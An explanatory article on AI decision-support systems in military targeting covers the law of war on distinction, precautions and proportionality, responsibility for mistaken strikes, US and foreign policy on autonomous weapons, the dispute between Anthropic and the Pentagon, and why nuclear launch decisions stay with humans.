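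| Detect and destroy enemy units without human intervention | 3.89 | 4.31 | 4.15 | 5.06 |

The autonomous weapon had the least support in all nine countries, but its average fell below the midpoint only in the UK. The same people agreed strongly that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. Americans gave that statement an average of 6.05 out of 7, but they also gave the autonomous weapon 4.31. The wording may explain part of this, since the question described a "defense system" that destroys "enemy units" and did not mention civilians, and many people may accept a machine that returns fire but object to one that searches for targets.

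People's general views of AI predicted their answers best. Those who rated AI's benefits to society one point higher rated the military uses 0.45 points higher on average, with their other answers held constant. People who were more willing to accept military force also supported these uses more. Moral opposition to autonomous weapons predicted lower support for the autonomous weapon, but had almost no relation to support for the six uses taken together. Surprisingly, people who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more favorable to its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them may expect rivals to use military AI anyway, but this can't be confirmed from the survey.

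The question about air strikes comes closest to describing Maven, and people were fairly comfortable with the use it described. It did not specify whether anyone would check the targets, or for how long, so the answers don't show whether people would accept a 20-second review. Many people had no opinion. In France, only 567 of the 1,000 respondents rated all six uses. The survey ended on March 2, 2026, two days after the war with Iran began, so very few respondents could have known about the school in Minab.

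## What does the law of war require of the person who approves?

Meaningful human control is only a proposed standard, but anyone who approves a strike already has duties under the law of war, also called international humanitarian law. The main treaty on attacks is *Additional Protocol I* (1977), which supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. It requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians (distinction), take precautions, and refrain from attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm (proportionality).

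The United States, Israel and Iran are not parties to *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, which 175 states had ratified by June 2025, according to the encyclopedia article of that name. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it but never ratified it, while Israel, India and Turkey did not sign. Customary law still binds these states. It consists of rules that states generally follow because they accept them as law. Distinction is one of these rules, and the ICRC also counts proportionality and precautions among them. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, thinks the duty to verify targets is probably customary too, in both civil wars and wars between states.

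As a hypothetical example of these duties, a colonel has to approve or reject a strike on a two-story house in a town. An AI-DSS has labeled the house "brigade command post" with a confidence of 0.91. The system has detected radio signals, new antennas on the roof and cars that arrive at night. A clinic stands 40 meters from the house.

### Distinction

Under Article 52, the house is a lawful target only if it passes two tests. Its nature, location, purpose or use must make "an effective contribution to military action," and destroying it must offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. A command post passes both while the brigade's staff work there. If they left for good last night, the house is probably a civilian object again, even if the database still lists it as a command post.

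The software can supply the transmitter's position, dated images of the roof and a comparison with known command posts. The house would be a lawful target if officers were directing a battle from it. Wolf calls such a feature "legally determinative" and distinguishes it from proxy features, such as antennas, that tend to occur alongside it. Soldiers have always used proxies. A uniform, for example, is only a sign that someone belongs to the enemy's army, though a very reliable one in a war between regular armies. Antennas and night traffic are much less reliable, and the colonel has to judge whether all the signs together are enough.

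If attackers doubt whether a house or school is in military use, Article 52 requires them to presume that it is not. The Protocol gives no percentage, so an AI system's score of 0.91 can't settle whether doubt remains. The rule can't forbid every strike that involves any doubt, because commanders are almost never certain. But a score may be much less reliable than it seems if nobody has checked the system's scores against real results.

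### Precautions

Article 57 requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and to choose weapons and tactics that avoid or at least minimize civilian harm. If several targets would bring a similar advantage, they must pick the one that endangers civilians least. They must also warn civilians when circumstances permit. If it becomes apparent after approval that the target is not military, the force must cancel or suspend the attack.

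Planners have these duties too, so the colonel is not the only person who must verify the target. Wolf argues that the duty covers every stage at which a civilian could end up on the list, including the choice of software, the features it uses and the score that counts as a match. Otherwise a force could decide carefully that enemy officers are lawful targets and then be careless about identifying who is an officer.

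Much depends on the word "feasible," which usually means practicable or practically possible, taking both humanitarian and military considerations into account. The ICRC's online casebook lists factors such as the urgency of the target, the accuracy of the available weapons and the safety of the attacker's own forces, and notes that the meaning often remains controversial. Wolf weighs the civilians a precaution would save against its military disadvantages. Suppose a slower version of the software makes half as many errors. In a list of 1,000 proposals, it would remove 100 errors if the faster version got 2 in 10 wrong, but only five if the faster version got 1 in 100 wrong. The same delay could be legally required in the first case and not in the second.

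For the command post, the software can also compare ways to attack.

| Option | Chance of destroying the command post | Expected deaths at the clinic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large bomb at 11 a.m. | 95% | 8 |
| Small bomb at 11 a.m. | 85% | 2 |
| Small bomb at 3 a.m. | 85% | Fewer than 1 |

Even if eight deaths would not be excessive for destroying a brigade's headquarters, the first option could still be unlawful, because the colonel must take feasible steps to reduce the harm and waiting until night would avoid nearly all of it. But she has to judge whether the enemy staff will still be there at 3 a.m., and what harm a failed strike could bring to her own troops. She also has to decide whether to send a drone for another look before striking. A second look is easily feasible if the strike can wait until tomorrow, but perhaps not if the brigade is about to order a rocket attack.

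### Proportionality

Articles 51(5)(b) and 57 prohibit an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated." Deaths, injuries and damage to civilian property all count. Under this rule, the lawfulness of the colonel's decision depends on what she could expect before the attack, even if the actual harm turns out to be much greater or smaller.

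Software can help most with estimating the expected harm, including how many people are in the clinic at each hour and how far the blast will reach. Commanders in some countries already use computerized casualty estimates as one source of information, according to the ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*. The value of the command post is harder to estimate because it depends on the battle plan. Destroying it an hour before the brigade attacks is worth far more than destroying it after the brigade has been beaten.

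Even perfect estimates of civilian deaths and military advantage would not show whether a strike is proportionate, because the two have no common unit. Lawyers therefore ask what a reasonable commander with the same information would have decided. A fixed limit on civilian deaths, like those that officers said were used in Gaza, can't replace that judgment. Two civilian deaths may be excessive if the target is a house containing one clerk and a radio. A limit can sensibly determine who must approve a strike, but a strike below it may still be unlawful.

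A low casualty estimate can't make up for doubt about the target. If a house belongs to a family who are away, bombing it is unlawful even though nobody would die. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that civilians will gradually lose protection if states substitute probabilistic outputs for legal assessment.

### Relying on advice a commander cannot explain

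Suppose the colonel can't find out why the software scored the house 0.91. The Protocol's rules on attacks don't explicitly require her to be able to explain a piece of intelligence. Commanders have long relied on informants whose motives they couldn't check and on technical analysis they couldn't have done themselves.

Critics answer that an AI decision-support system does more than inform. In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) examine Israel's reported use of such systems since October 2023. They argue that the software increasingly takes part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, which could limit or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. Small Wars Journal's *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole?* (2026) proposes a stricter test, under which an operator who can't say why the software recommended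 a target can't legally validate it. The operator wouldn't need to understand the code, but would have to know what information the software uses, how it reaches a recommendation and where it fails.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that people, not systems, must determine whether an attack is lawful, and that they remain accountable for that decision. They may use an AI decision-support system, but its output must never be the sole basis for a legal assessment, and they need to check it against all other reasonably available intelligence. The ICRC also wants developers to show users how inputs led to outputs. It calls for a ban on autonomous weapons whose workings and effects a user can't understand, predict and explain. It proposes no such general ban on decision-support systems, presumably because a person can still compare the advice with other evidence before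 acting on it.

Wolf doubts that anyone could retrace a recommendation built from many features in the time a military operation allows. He finds two other checks more realistic. The colonel could look at some of the data and ask, "Does this look right?" Or she could test for something the software has not used. By this standard, the Israeli officers who reportedly confirmed only that a target was male applied an additional test, but it could catch few mistakes.

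Requiring new evidence is a better safeguard than requiring an explanation, because a clear explanation can still be wrong. But the colonel can tell whether evidence is new only if she knows what the software has already used. So she needs to know where the software's evidence came from, even if she may not need to know its reasoning. The Cove, a professional forum of the Australian Army, suggests that legal officers ask whether the target is lawful "on the verification we hold, independent of the AI."

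Defenders of Israel's practice say its forces already work this way. An article in the legal magazine JUSTICE argues that Israel uses AI only in the early, intelligence-gathering phase, and that other staff then corroborate the findings and legal advisers review the attack. That procedure would meet the ICRC's condition, but approving a name in 20 seconds without seeing the intelligence would not.

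### AI as a precaution

The duty to take feasible precautions can also be a reason to use AI. The ICRC suggests tools that track civilians, recognize protective emblems such as the red cross, gather public information about who lives in a city, or help choose a less harmful weapon. Wolf adds that there is no intrinsic reason why an AI-DSS would wrongly flag civilians more often than people do without one.

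Software that could compare every target with public maps in a few seconds would take almost no effort to use, and it might have found the school in Minab. Under Wolf's reading of "feasible," the law would require such a check even if it benefited civilians only modestly. A force that had the software but didn't use it might violate Article 57, even if its officers were as careful as their predecessors.

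This argument is strong for software that warns of civilians but weaker for software that proposes targets, because a force may use the time it saves to find more targets. Wolf accepts that a force deciding how much to verify may count the targets it would not get to as a military disadvantage. The ICRC recommends "tactical patience," which can mean slowing down to leave time for deliberation. A commander whose software proposed 1,000 targets in a morning can't convincingly say there was no time to check them, unless something other than their number made them urgent.

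### The responsibility gap

Suppose the software placed the transmitter 40 meters too far east, and the bomb hits the clinic and kills twelve people. The colonel had relied on a system that had passed its tests and on a second report that seemed to confirm the location. The analyst had received a target that others had marked as validated. The engineer who wrote the location software two years earlier had met the army's specification. If each of them acted reasonably, nobody seems to be responsible.

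An article in Small Wars Journal discusses a hospital that software labels a command center. It argues against holding the last operator responsible by default, since that person may have had neither the time nor the information to contest the recommendation. Assigning legal responsibility this way would create what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", in which a person takes the blame for the failure of a system they had little control over.

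Long before AI, weapons sometimes killed people through nobody's fault, as when a shell with a hidden defect fell short. With an AI-DSS, however, a force can often predict how many errors will occur but not where. The decision to use the software despite those expected errors can be examined even if every individual approval was reasonable.

Command responsibility is one possible way to fill the gap. Under Articles 86 and 87 of the Protocol, commanders must prevent and punish violations by the people under them. They can be responsible if they had information that should have alerted them to a violation and did not take feasible steps to stop it. A general who learns that reviewers approve every target in eight seconds and does nothing fits this rule. The clinic case is a poor fit because software is not a subordinate and no person may have committed a violation. The colonel answers directly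 for her own decision, but she has a good defense if she did everything feasible.

State responsibility doesn't depend on finding a guilty individual. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts of its armed forces and liable to pay compensation for violations. In principle, this fills much of the accountability gap left when no individual is guilty. But there must still be a violation, and lawyers disagree about whether a reasonable mistake is one. Victims also seldom have access to a court that can order a foreign state to pay.

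Duties to test the system address the error closest to its source. Article 36 of the Protocol requires parties to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful. The ICRC says that these reviews must cover an AI-DSS that forms part of how a force uses its weapons, and must consider automation bias. It also recommends tests with realistic civilian activity, new tests after every significant change, and a record, available to users, of the system's limitations. The Cove raises the question of whether a force must repeat its legal review when a supplier updates or replaces the underlying model.

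These duties fall mainly on states, and much of what the ICRC asks for is recommendation rather than settled law. Sowemimo (2026) considers the existing legal frameworks structurally deficient for AI-assisted targeting. He proposes rules that would divide liability among those involved, standards for auditing systems, and a required minimum of human verification.

### Honest mistakes and recklessness

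Even a clear failure to take precautions is usually not a war crime. In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), the legal researcher Marta Bo explains that the crime requires someone to willfully attack civilians or launch an indiscriminate attack. A person who honestly mistakes a clinic for a command post does not intend to attack a clinic.

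Four versions of a strike on a working clinic with no military use show how much depends on the colonel's state of mind.

| What the colonel did | Did she take feasible precautions? | Is it a war crime? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checked everything available, all of which wrongly indicated a command post | Probably | No |
| Forgot to open a new image that showed the clinic's sign | No | Usually not, because she was negligent |
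| Saw the sign, realized it might be a clinic and approved anyway | No | Possibly, because she was reckless |
| Knew it was a clinic | No | Yes |

Courts differ on whether recklessness, which means consciously accepting a serious risk, is enough to convict someone of a war crime. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted it for attacks on civilians, but the statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge.

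Since nobody can observe what an officer was thinking, Bo argues that a gross failure to verify a target can serve as evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. She considers the failure at Minab so obvious that it would be hard to deny that those responsible at least consciously accepted the risk. That goes a little too far, because incompetence can also produce obvious mistakes. Later reports that commanders bypassed alerts about old intelligence are stronger evidence of recklessness. But a prosecutor would probably still have to show that the commanders recognized a serious risk to civilians, not just that they knew some entries on a long list were out of date.

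The law is harder to apply when a commander knows an AI-DSS's error rate. Suppose he knows that 10 percent of the names on its list are wrong and approves 30 of them without further checks. He can say that each man was probably a militant. But if the errors are independent, the chance that all 30 names are right is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 percent, so he can be almost certain that he has ordered an attack on at least one civilian. It is unsettled whether a court should judge each strike separately or the list as a whole.

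Knowing the error rate can't be enough to convict the person who approved a strike, because every way of finding targets has one. It would be fairer to ask whether they could have checked further and chose not to. Answering that requires records of what they saw and when. Bo warns that opaque AI could seriously hamper such investigations, and suggests that better decision logs would help.

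## What do governments and AI suppliers require?

The law of war imposes duties on anyone who approves a strike, but it gives little detail on how a force should build, buy or test the software that proposes strikes. Governments add their own policies, and AI companies set terms of sale. Most of these rules concern weapons that can attack by themselves, and few apply to software that only advises.

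### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The directive does not ban these weapons. The Department of Defense's January 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force."

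It does not define "appropriate." *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) reports that Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service reads the phrase as requiring human involvement in how, when, where and why a force uses a weapon, but not manual control of it. On that reading, a commander who studies a stretch of desert, concludes that only enemy tanks are there and sends a drone to hunt them has exercised judgment, even if nobody looks at each tank before the drone hits it. That is much less than the control over individual attacks that Article 36 asked for in 2013.

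Three senior officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs take part both times. The first review covers the design and the plans for testing. Among other things, the officials must verify that the weapon will stay within the area and time its commander intends, and will stop or ask an operator if it can't. The second review covers results, including tests against a realistic enemy, operator training and a completed legal review. If developers substantially change the algorithms or the intended targets, the weapon needs both approvals again. The deputy defense secretary can waive these requirements for "urgent military need."

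How much of the process applies depends on what the software is attached to. The same truck detector could fall into any of the first three rows of the table.

| Use | Category in the directive | Senior review? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A headquarters program lists trucks, and an officer approves strikes on them | Not a weapon system, so outside the directive | No |
| An armed drone marks trucks, and its operator picks the one to attack | Semi-autonomous weapon | No |
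| An armed drone attacks any truck of one model that it finds in a district | Autonomous weapon | Yes, twice |
| A ship's gun fires at incoming missiles while an operator supervises | Autonomous weapon for local defense | No |

The third case counts as autonomous because a type of truck is not a "specific target group," as a particular column of trucks would be. An operator who selects only a type leaves the choice of targets to the drone.

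Maven belongs in the first row. Even if the Pentagon treated it as part of a weapon, it would probably not need senior review, because the directive classes weapons that cue targets to an operator or prioritize selected targets as semi-autonomous, as long as the operator still decides which targets to attack. The directive also requires weapons to use data sources that the relevant personnel can audit and explain. An officer reviewing thirty buildings from a headquarters program needs such sources at least as much as a drone operator does, but the requirement doesn't cover the program. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, apply to the program and call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and traceable methods, but they are general and don't require the two-stage approval.

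### Orders to move faster

On January 9, 2026, Hegseth issued a memorandum on AI strategy. Basumallik and colleagues quote him writing that "speed wins" and accepting the risks of "imperfect alignment" as smaller than those of moving too slowly. (Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what its developers and users intend.) In the memorandum, Hegseth also told officials to add a standard clause to AI contracts within 180 days, allowing the military any lawful use of the product.

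President Trump went further on June 5 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered agencies to revise their buying procedures within 120 days so they can quickly adopt the most advanced models from several suppliers. It gave Hegseth 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews of the directive after that. It set almost no requirements for the content of the update beyond respect for the chain of command and consistency with the memorandum's own policy. NOTUS described the directive as a relatively obscure document that had become central to the debate over military AI.

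The order does not require a person to approve strikes. It keeps commanders accountable for lawful use and calls for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable." It defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor and correct a system, which is compatible with a human on the loop. Its scope is broader than the directive's, because it covers all AI in national security, including targeting software. Officials had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing such systems. Good methods could improve Maven's reliability more than any rule about weapons. But Trump also rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum and its accompanying guidance, which had listed prohibited uses and required extra safeguards for high-impact ones. He left the replacement policy to be written later.

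Two provisions are aimed at suppliers. Agencies must ensure that no company can prevent the use of a system the military depends on, degrade it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. There is a good case for this. A headquarters can't have its targeting software fail during a battle because of a contract dispute, and analysts who have learned what mistakes one version makes should know when the supplier replaces it.

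Under the other provision, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the order's policies, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads this as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, though the text is less explicit. A usage limit in a contract is a promise by the customer and doesn't let the supplier turn anything off. A model trained to refuse certain requests is closer to what the order forbids, because the refusal does prevent a use.

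### What Congress has already enacted

Congress writes most of its rules for the military into the annual National Defense Authorization Act. For several years it has used the act to find out what the Pentagon does with Directive 3000.09, without changing the directive. The 2024 act requires the Pentagon to brief the defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive. The 2025 act requires annual reports on lethal autonomous weapons through 2029. Under the 2026 act, the Pentagon must also notify the committees in writing within 30 days of granting a waiver, stating the reasons, the weapon and the expected duration. Basumallik and colleagues point out that nobody has to tell Congress if a waiver lasts longer than expected.

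None of these reporting rules covers software that only advises, but another section of the 2026 act does. It orders the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing AI models by June 2027 and to assess every major AI system by January 2028. A system is "major" if it is in operational use and at least 500 people in the department use it in a year. Maven, which had 20,000 active users in 2025, qualifies.

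This is probably the most relevant US statute for AI-DSS, but its deadline for the assessments falls almost two years after the first strikes on Iran. Congress named the subjects, such as performance, testing and ethical principles, but set no minimum for any of them, so a detector with many false alarms could go through an assessment without any breach of the law. The threshold of 500 users is also the wrong test for targeting systems. Basumallik and colleagues note that some of the most powerful systems may have few users. A program that forty officers use to choose targets could matter far more than an email-writing program with ten thousand users.

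### Proposals in the 2027 defense bill

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a much more detailed set of rules as part of its draft for 2027. Most of the language came from a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reported that parts came from a bill by Senator Mark Kelly intended to keep humans in authority over lethal force.

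The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and tries to specify what it requires. Human operators would need the ability and enough monitoring data to supervise a system, intervene or end its action, and take manual control if it fails. The system would have to record the data and logic it used to select targets. The draft would write the directive's review process into law, so that a defense secretary could no longer abolish it alone, and it would set criteria for testing. It would also create a repository for failures, unintended behavior and near misses, and ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon.

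The records would probably help targeting the most. After Minab, investigators with a log of where the label "military" came from and how old the evidence was would have known whether Maven had only passed on the old entry or had added to the mistake. A repository could spare operators the problem the Patriot crews had in 2003, if the people at the consoles can read it.

The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation would need staff to carry out the testing rules, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two thirds. The committee also urged the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI. Basumallik and colleagues add that the draft doesn't mention the directive's waiver, so it is uncertain whether urgent need could still justify waiving the reviews.

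The House Armed Services Committee's draft was looser and would give the Pentagon a year, instead of Trump's 90 days, to update its policy on autonomous weapons. The policy would have to include procedures for identifying who is responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending a use of force. These procedures would cover "artificial intelligence-enabled systems" as well as autonomous ones, which suggests they could apply to a strike that Maven proposed. The draft's contents also list a separate section on incidents and vulnerabilities.

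In *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) welcomed the Senate proposals but found important gaps in how they protect civilians. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress called for strong safeguards in the final act.

The Senate committee's rules stalled on July 14, when the Senate voted 50 to 46 in favor of taking up the bill, short of the 60 votes needed, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) notes that by mid-October the full House had passed its version, while the Senate's had only cleared committee.

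The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) followed on December 8 as a new text. It refers to a joint explanatory statement, which normally accompanies a compromise between the two chambers. Its titles on procurement and on research and testing include requirements for the autonomy of uncrewed ships and a trial of tools that protect the data in AI systems. The Senate's rules on human judgment are not in those two titles, but they could be elsewhere, because the House committee had put its own AI sections in a later title, on cyberspace. Neither the June draft nor these two titles can establish whether the rules on supervision, target records or the incident repository survived. The text becomes law only if both chambers pass it and the president signs it.

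### Anthropic and the Pentagon

While Congress debated, the sharpest argument over limits on military AI was between the Pentagon and one of its suppliers, Anthropic. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

Hegseth's January memorandum conflicted with those terms, since both uses might be lawful in some form. In late February the defense secretary met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and demanded that the company accept all lawful uses by February 27. Amodei refused, even though the Pentagon threatened to compel the company under the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in emergencies, or declare it a supply chain risk.

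The Pentagon and Anthropic described their dispute differently. TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* reports that the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for autonomous weapons and surveillance. The Pentagon's spokesman denied that it wanted either and said the issue was whether a company could dictate terms to the military. Amodei argued that today's models were not reliable enough for weapons that operate without human involvement, but he did not rule out such weapons forever.

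Both had a point. An elected government is a better authority on the use of force than a company's executives, whom voters can't remove. But a supplier knows its product's weaknesses better than most customers do, and it isn't taking over military command when it refuses to sell software for a job it thinks the software will fail at. The Pentagon could also buy from another supplier, as customers normally do when they dislike the terms.

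On February 27, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave some of them six months to switch. Hegseth announced a "supply-chain risk" label for the company and said that military contractors could no longer do business with it. The label is more typical for companies suspected of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). The war with Iran began the next day, with Claude still running inside Maven.

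Anthropic sued in California and Washington in March. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, reports that Lin found no meaningful threat to national security in Anthropic's products and called the designation "unlawful retaliation." According to Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, the final order permanently blocked the designation, the instruction to federal agencies, and the ban on contractors' unrelated business with the company. The order left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier.

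On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court found "ample support" for it, that one judge dissented, and that Anthropic was weighing its options. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) described the ruling as a victory for Trump and the Pentagon. The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the Pentagon had relied on two different procurement laws, and challenges under one of them go directly to the appeals court. Anthropic therefore won against the wider campaign but lost on one version of the label. Neither court had to decide how far a commander may rely on AI when choosing targets.

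### What other suppliers accepted

Within hours of Trump's order against Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to deploy its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. The agreement allows the models to be used for all lawful purposes, but OpenAI said it kept limits similar to Anthropic's. Under the published wording, the military will not use the models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The models run only in the cloud, with OpenAI's own safeguards, so they can't be installed on a drone.

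That wording is weaker than a ban because it forbids only what other rules already forbid. Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment," not human control of each attack, so a drone that passed both senior reviews could comply with the agreement. OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies in force when the parties signed, so loosening the directive later would not loosen the contract. The restriction to the cloud is firmer because it limits what the military can physically do with the model.

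Google reportedly agreed in April to let the government use its AI for any lawful purpose. The contract reportedly includes a statement that the AI is not intended for autonomous weapons or target selection without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no veto over lawful operations. Elon Musk's xAI had accepted all lawful uses in February without comparable public limits. In May the Pentagon announced agreements for lawful uses with more companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia.

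Anthropic's terms differed from the other known agreements mainly in who decides which uses are allowed. Its fixed prohibition would have applied even where the Pentagon's lawyers considered an autonomous weapon legal, while the other agreements leave that judgment largely to the government. Competition makes it hard for one company to insist on stricter terms, since the military can give the work to a rival.

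### Why targeting advice stays permitted

A ban on fully autonomous weapons, even Anthropic's, would not have stopped the military from using a model to pick targets, recommend the aircraft and draft the order. Such a ban doesn't apply as long as an officer then approves the strike, however quickly.

This is why Claude could work inside Maven without an exception to Anthropic's terms. Amodei had listed intelligence analysis and operational planning among the uses the company supported.

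Companies have practical reasons to draw the line at whether a weapon waits for a person's approval. That requirement is fairly easy to write into a contract and to check. It is harder to check whether the person reviewed the strike carefully, because that depends on staffing, orders and time, which a supplier can't see from outside a classified network. Armed forces also get much of AI's military value from analysis and planning, so they would be unlikely to buy a model that refused to help with either. Requiring approval still serves a purpose, because the officer can refuse a target.

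But the terms don't cover the failures seen in Gaza and at Minab, where people reportedly approved the targets. A supplier could address those failures by requiring in its contract that every recommendation display its sources and their dates, that the customer measure the error rate in each new region, and that the software log how long a reviewer had a file open. These conditions would not give the supplier a veto over any strike. Of the US proposals, the Senate committee's target records come closest to them. Just Security reports that there is no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means, so the term is a poor basis for rules about anything else.

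### Britain and China

The British Ministry of Defence's June 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement." That involvement can be supervision in real time or limits that people set in advance. The policy is more specific than the British promise of 2013, but looser than that promise sounded. The ministry has also argued that existing law makes a new treaty on autonomous weapons unnecessary.

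Unlike Directive 3000.09, the British policy sets out principles that apply to all military AI. Among other things, they require that people who use a system understand it well enough for their role. In November 2024 the ministry issued a directive on dependable AI, which assigns responsibility for risks throughout a system's life. Both British documents would cover software like Maven, but neither sets a minimum time or amount of evidence for approving a target.

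In 2018 China told the UN talks that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. But it defined these weapons narrowly, by five features. Among them are that nobody can stop the weapon once it starts, that it kills regardless of conditions and targets, and that it learns by itself in ways that exceed human expectations. Few armies would want such a weapon, and a drone that hunts for trucks but obeys a recall signal would fall outside the definition, although it would count as an autonomous weapon under the American one.

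In 2022 China proposed dividing autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which have roughly those five features, and "acceptable" ones, which remain under human control and would be regulated by states. Its 2021 position paper on military AI in general calls for human control of weapons and restraint in using AI to seek military superiority. The paper could cover decision support, but it has no procedure comparable to the American senior review. So China accepts in principle a ban that would prohibit very little, while Britain rejects a new ban but accepts a vaguer standard that covers more systems. Both countries' positions allow software to propose a target to a person.

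### International talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. In 2019 they agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. A group of experts from member states has since worked on the elements of a possible agreement. Its draft would prohibit weapons that can't be used lawfully and regulate the rest through limits on targets, duration and area. In September 2025, 42 states declared the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations.

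The group's mandate led up to the treaty's Seventh Review Conference, scheduled for November 16 to 20, 2026. The conference could open negotiations on a binding protocol or continue the talks, but members decide by consensus, so a single objection can block either. States that want a treaty could take the matter to the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough, or negotiate among themselves, as others did for the ban on landmines. Such a treaty would bind only the states that joined it, and the main military powers might stay out. Even if adopted, a protocol based on the draft would not cover AI-DSS, because the draft covers only systems that both select and engage a target.

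Other efforts are broader and weaker. None of those in the table creates binding obligations.

| Effort | Who supported it | Does it cover AI-DSS? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US-led Political Declaration, 2023 | Nearly 60 states, including the US and UK; not China or Russia | Yes, explicitly |
| REAIM summit, The Hague, 2023 | About 60 states, including the US and China | Yes, as military AI |
| REAIM summit, Seoul, 2024 | About 60 states, including the US and UK; not China | Yes, as military AI |
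| REAIM summit, A Coruña, 2026 | 35 of the 85 states attending; not the US or China | Yes, as military AI |
| General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, 2023 | 152 in favor, 4 against, 11 abstaining | No |
| General Assembly resolution on military AI, 2024 | 159 in favor, 2 against, 5 abstaining | Yes |

The Political Declaration fits software like Maven best because its description of military AI includes decision-support systems. The states that endorsed it promise to train the people who use or approve such systems to understand their limits and resist automation bias. They also promise to test systems throughout their life and to have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses. But each state judges its own compliance, and outsiders cannot check whether an officer has had the training.

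The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The summit documents have become more specific, and the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, no longer endorse them. Both endorsed a general call for responsible use in The Hague. China declined to endorse the more detailed document in Seoul, and neither country endorsed the one in Spain.

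In the first of its two resolutions, the General Assembly asked the UN secretary-general to collect views on autonomous weapons. In the second, it asked for views on military AI, with a focus on uses other than autonomous weapons. That brought decision support into the UN's work, and the ICRC's recommendations on AI-DSS come from its answer to that request. Neither request created a rule, and the US has become less willing to support even the talks on these weapons. In November 2025 it voted with Russia against a further resolution on autonomous weapons, which passed in committee by 156 votes to 5.

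## Why are nuclear launch decisions held to a stricter rule?

Governments have agreed on few specific limits for military AI, but several nuclear powers have promised that a human will decide whether to use a nuclear weapon. The main reason is the scale of a possible mistake. The strike on the Minab school killed more than 150 people, while a mistaken nuclear launch could kill millions and provoke a counterattack within the hour. A commander can call off an air strike until the bomb drops, but the nuclear powers have no known way to recall a ballistic missile in flight.

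Armed forces also give up little by making the promise. They want software to propose thousands of conventional targets because people can't do it fast enough, but a leader might face a nuclear launch decision only once in a lifetime, or never.

### From a satellite to the president

A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from a silo in Russia to the United States. Infrared satellites detect the heat of its engines within about a minute, and ground radars pick it up several minutes later, when it rises above their horizon. The US military wants confirmation from both kinds of sensor because they are unlikely to fail in the same way at the same time. Officers at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, then judge whether the attack is real. If they think it may be, senior commanders brief the president by phone on the attack and the available responses. The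 president can pick one of several prepared plans without anyone else's consent, and confirms his or her identity with a code.

The exact procedure is secret, but a rough timetable shows how little of the half hour remains for the decision.

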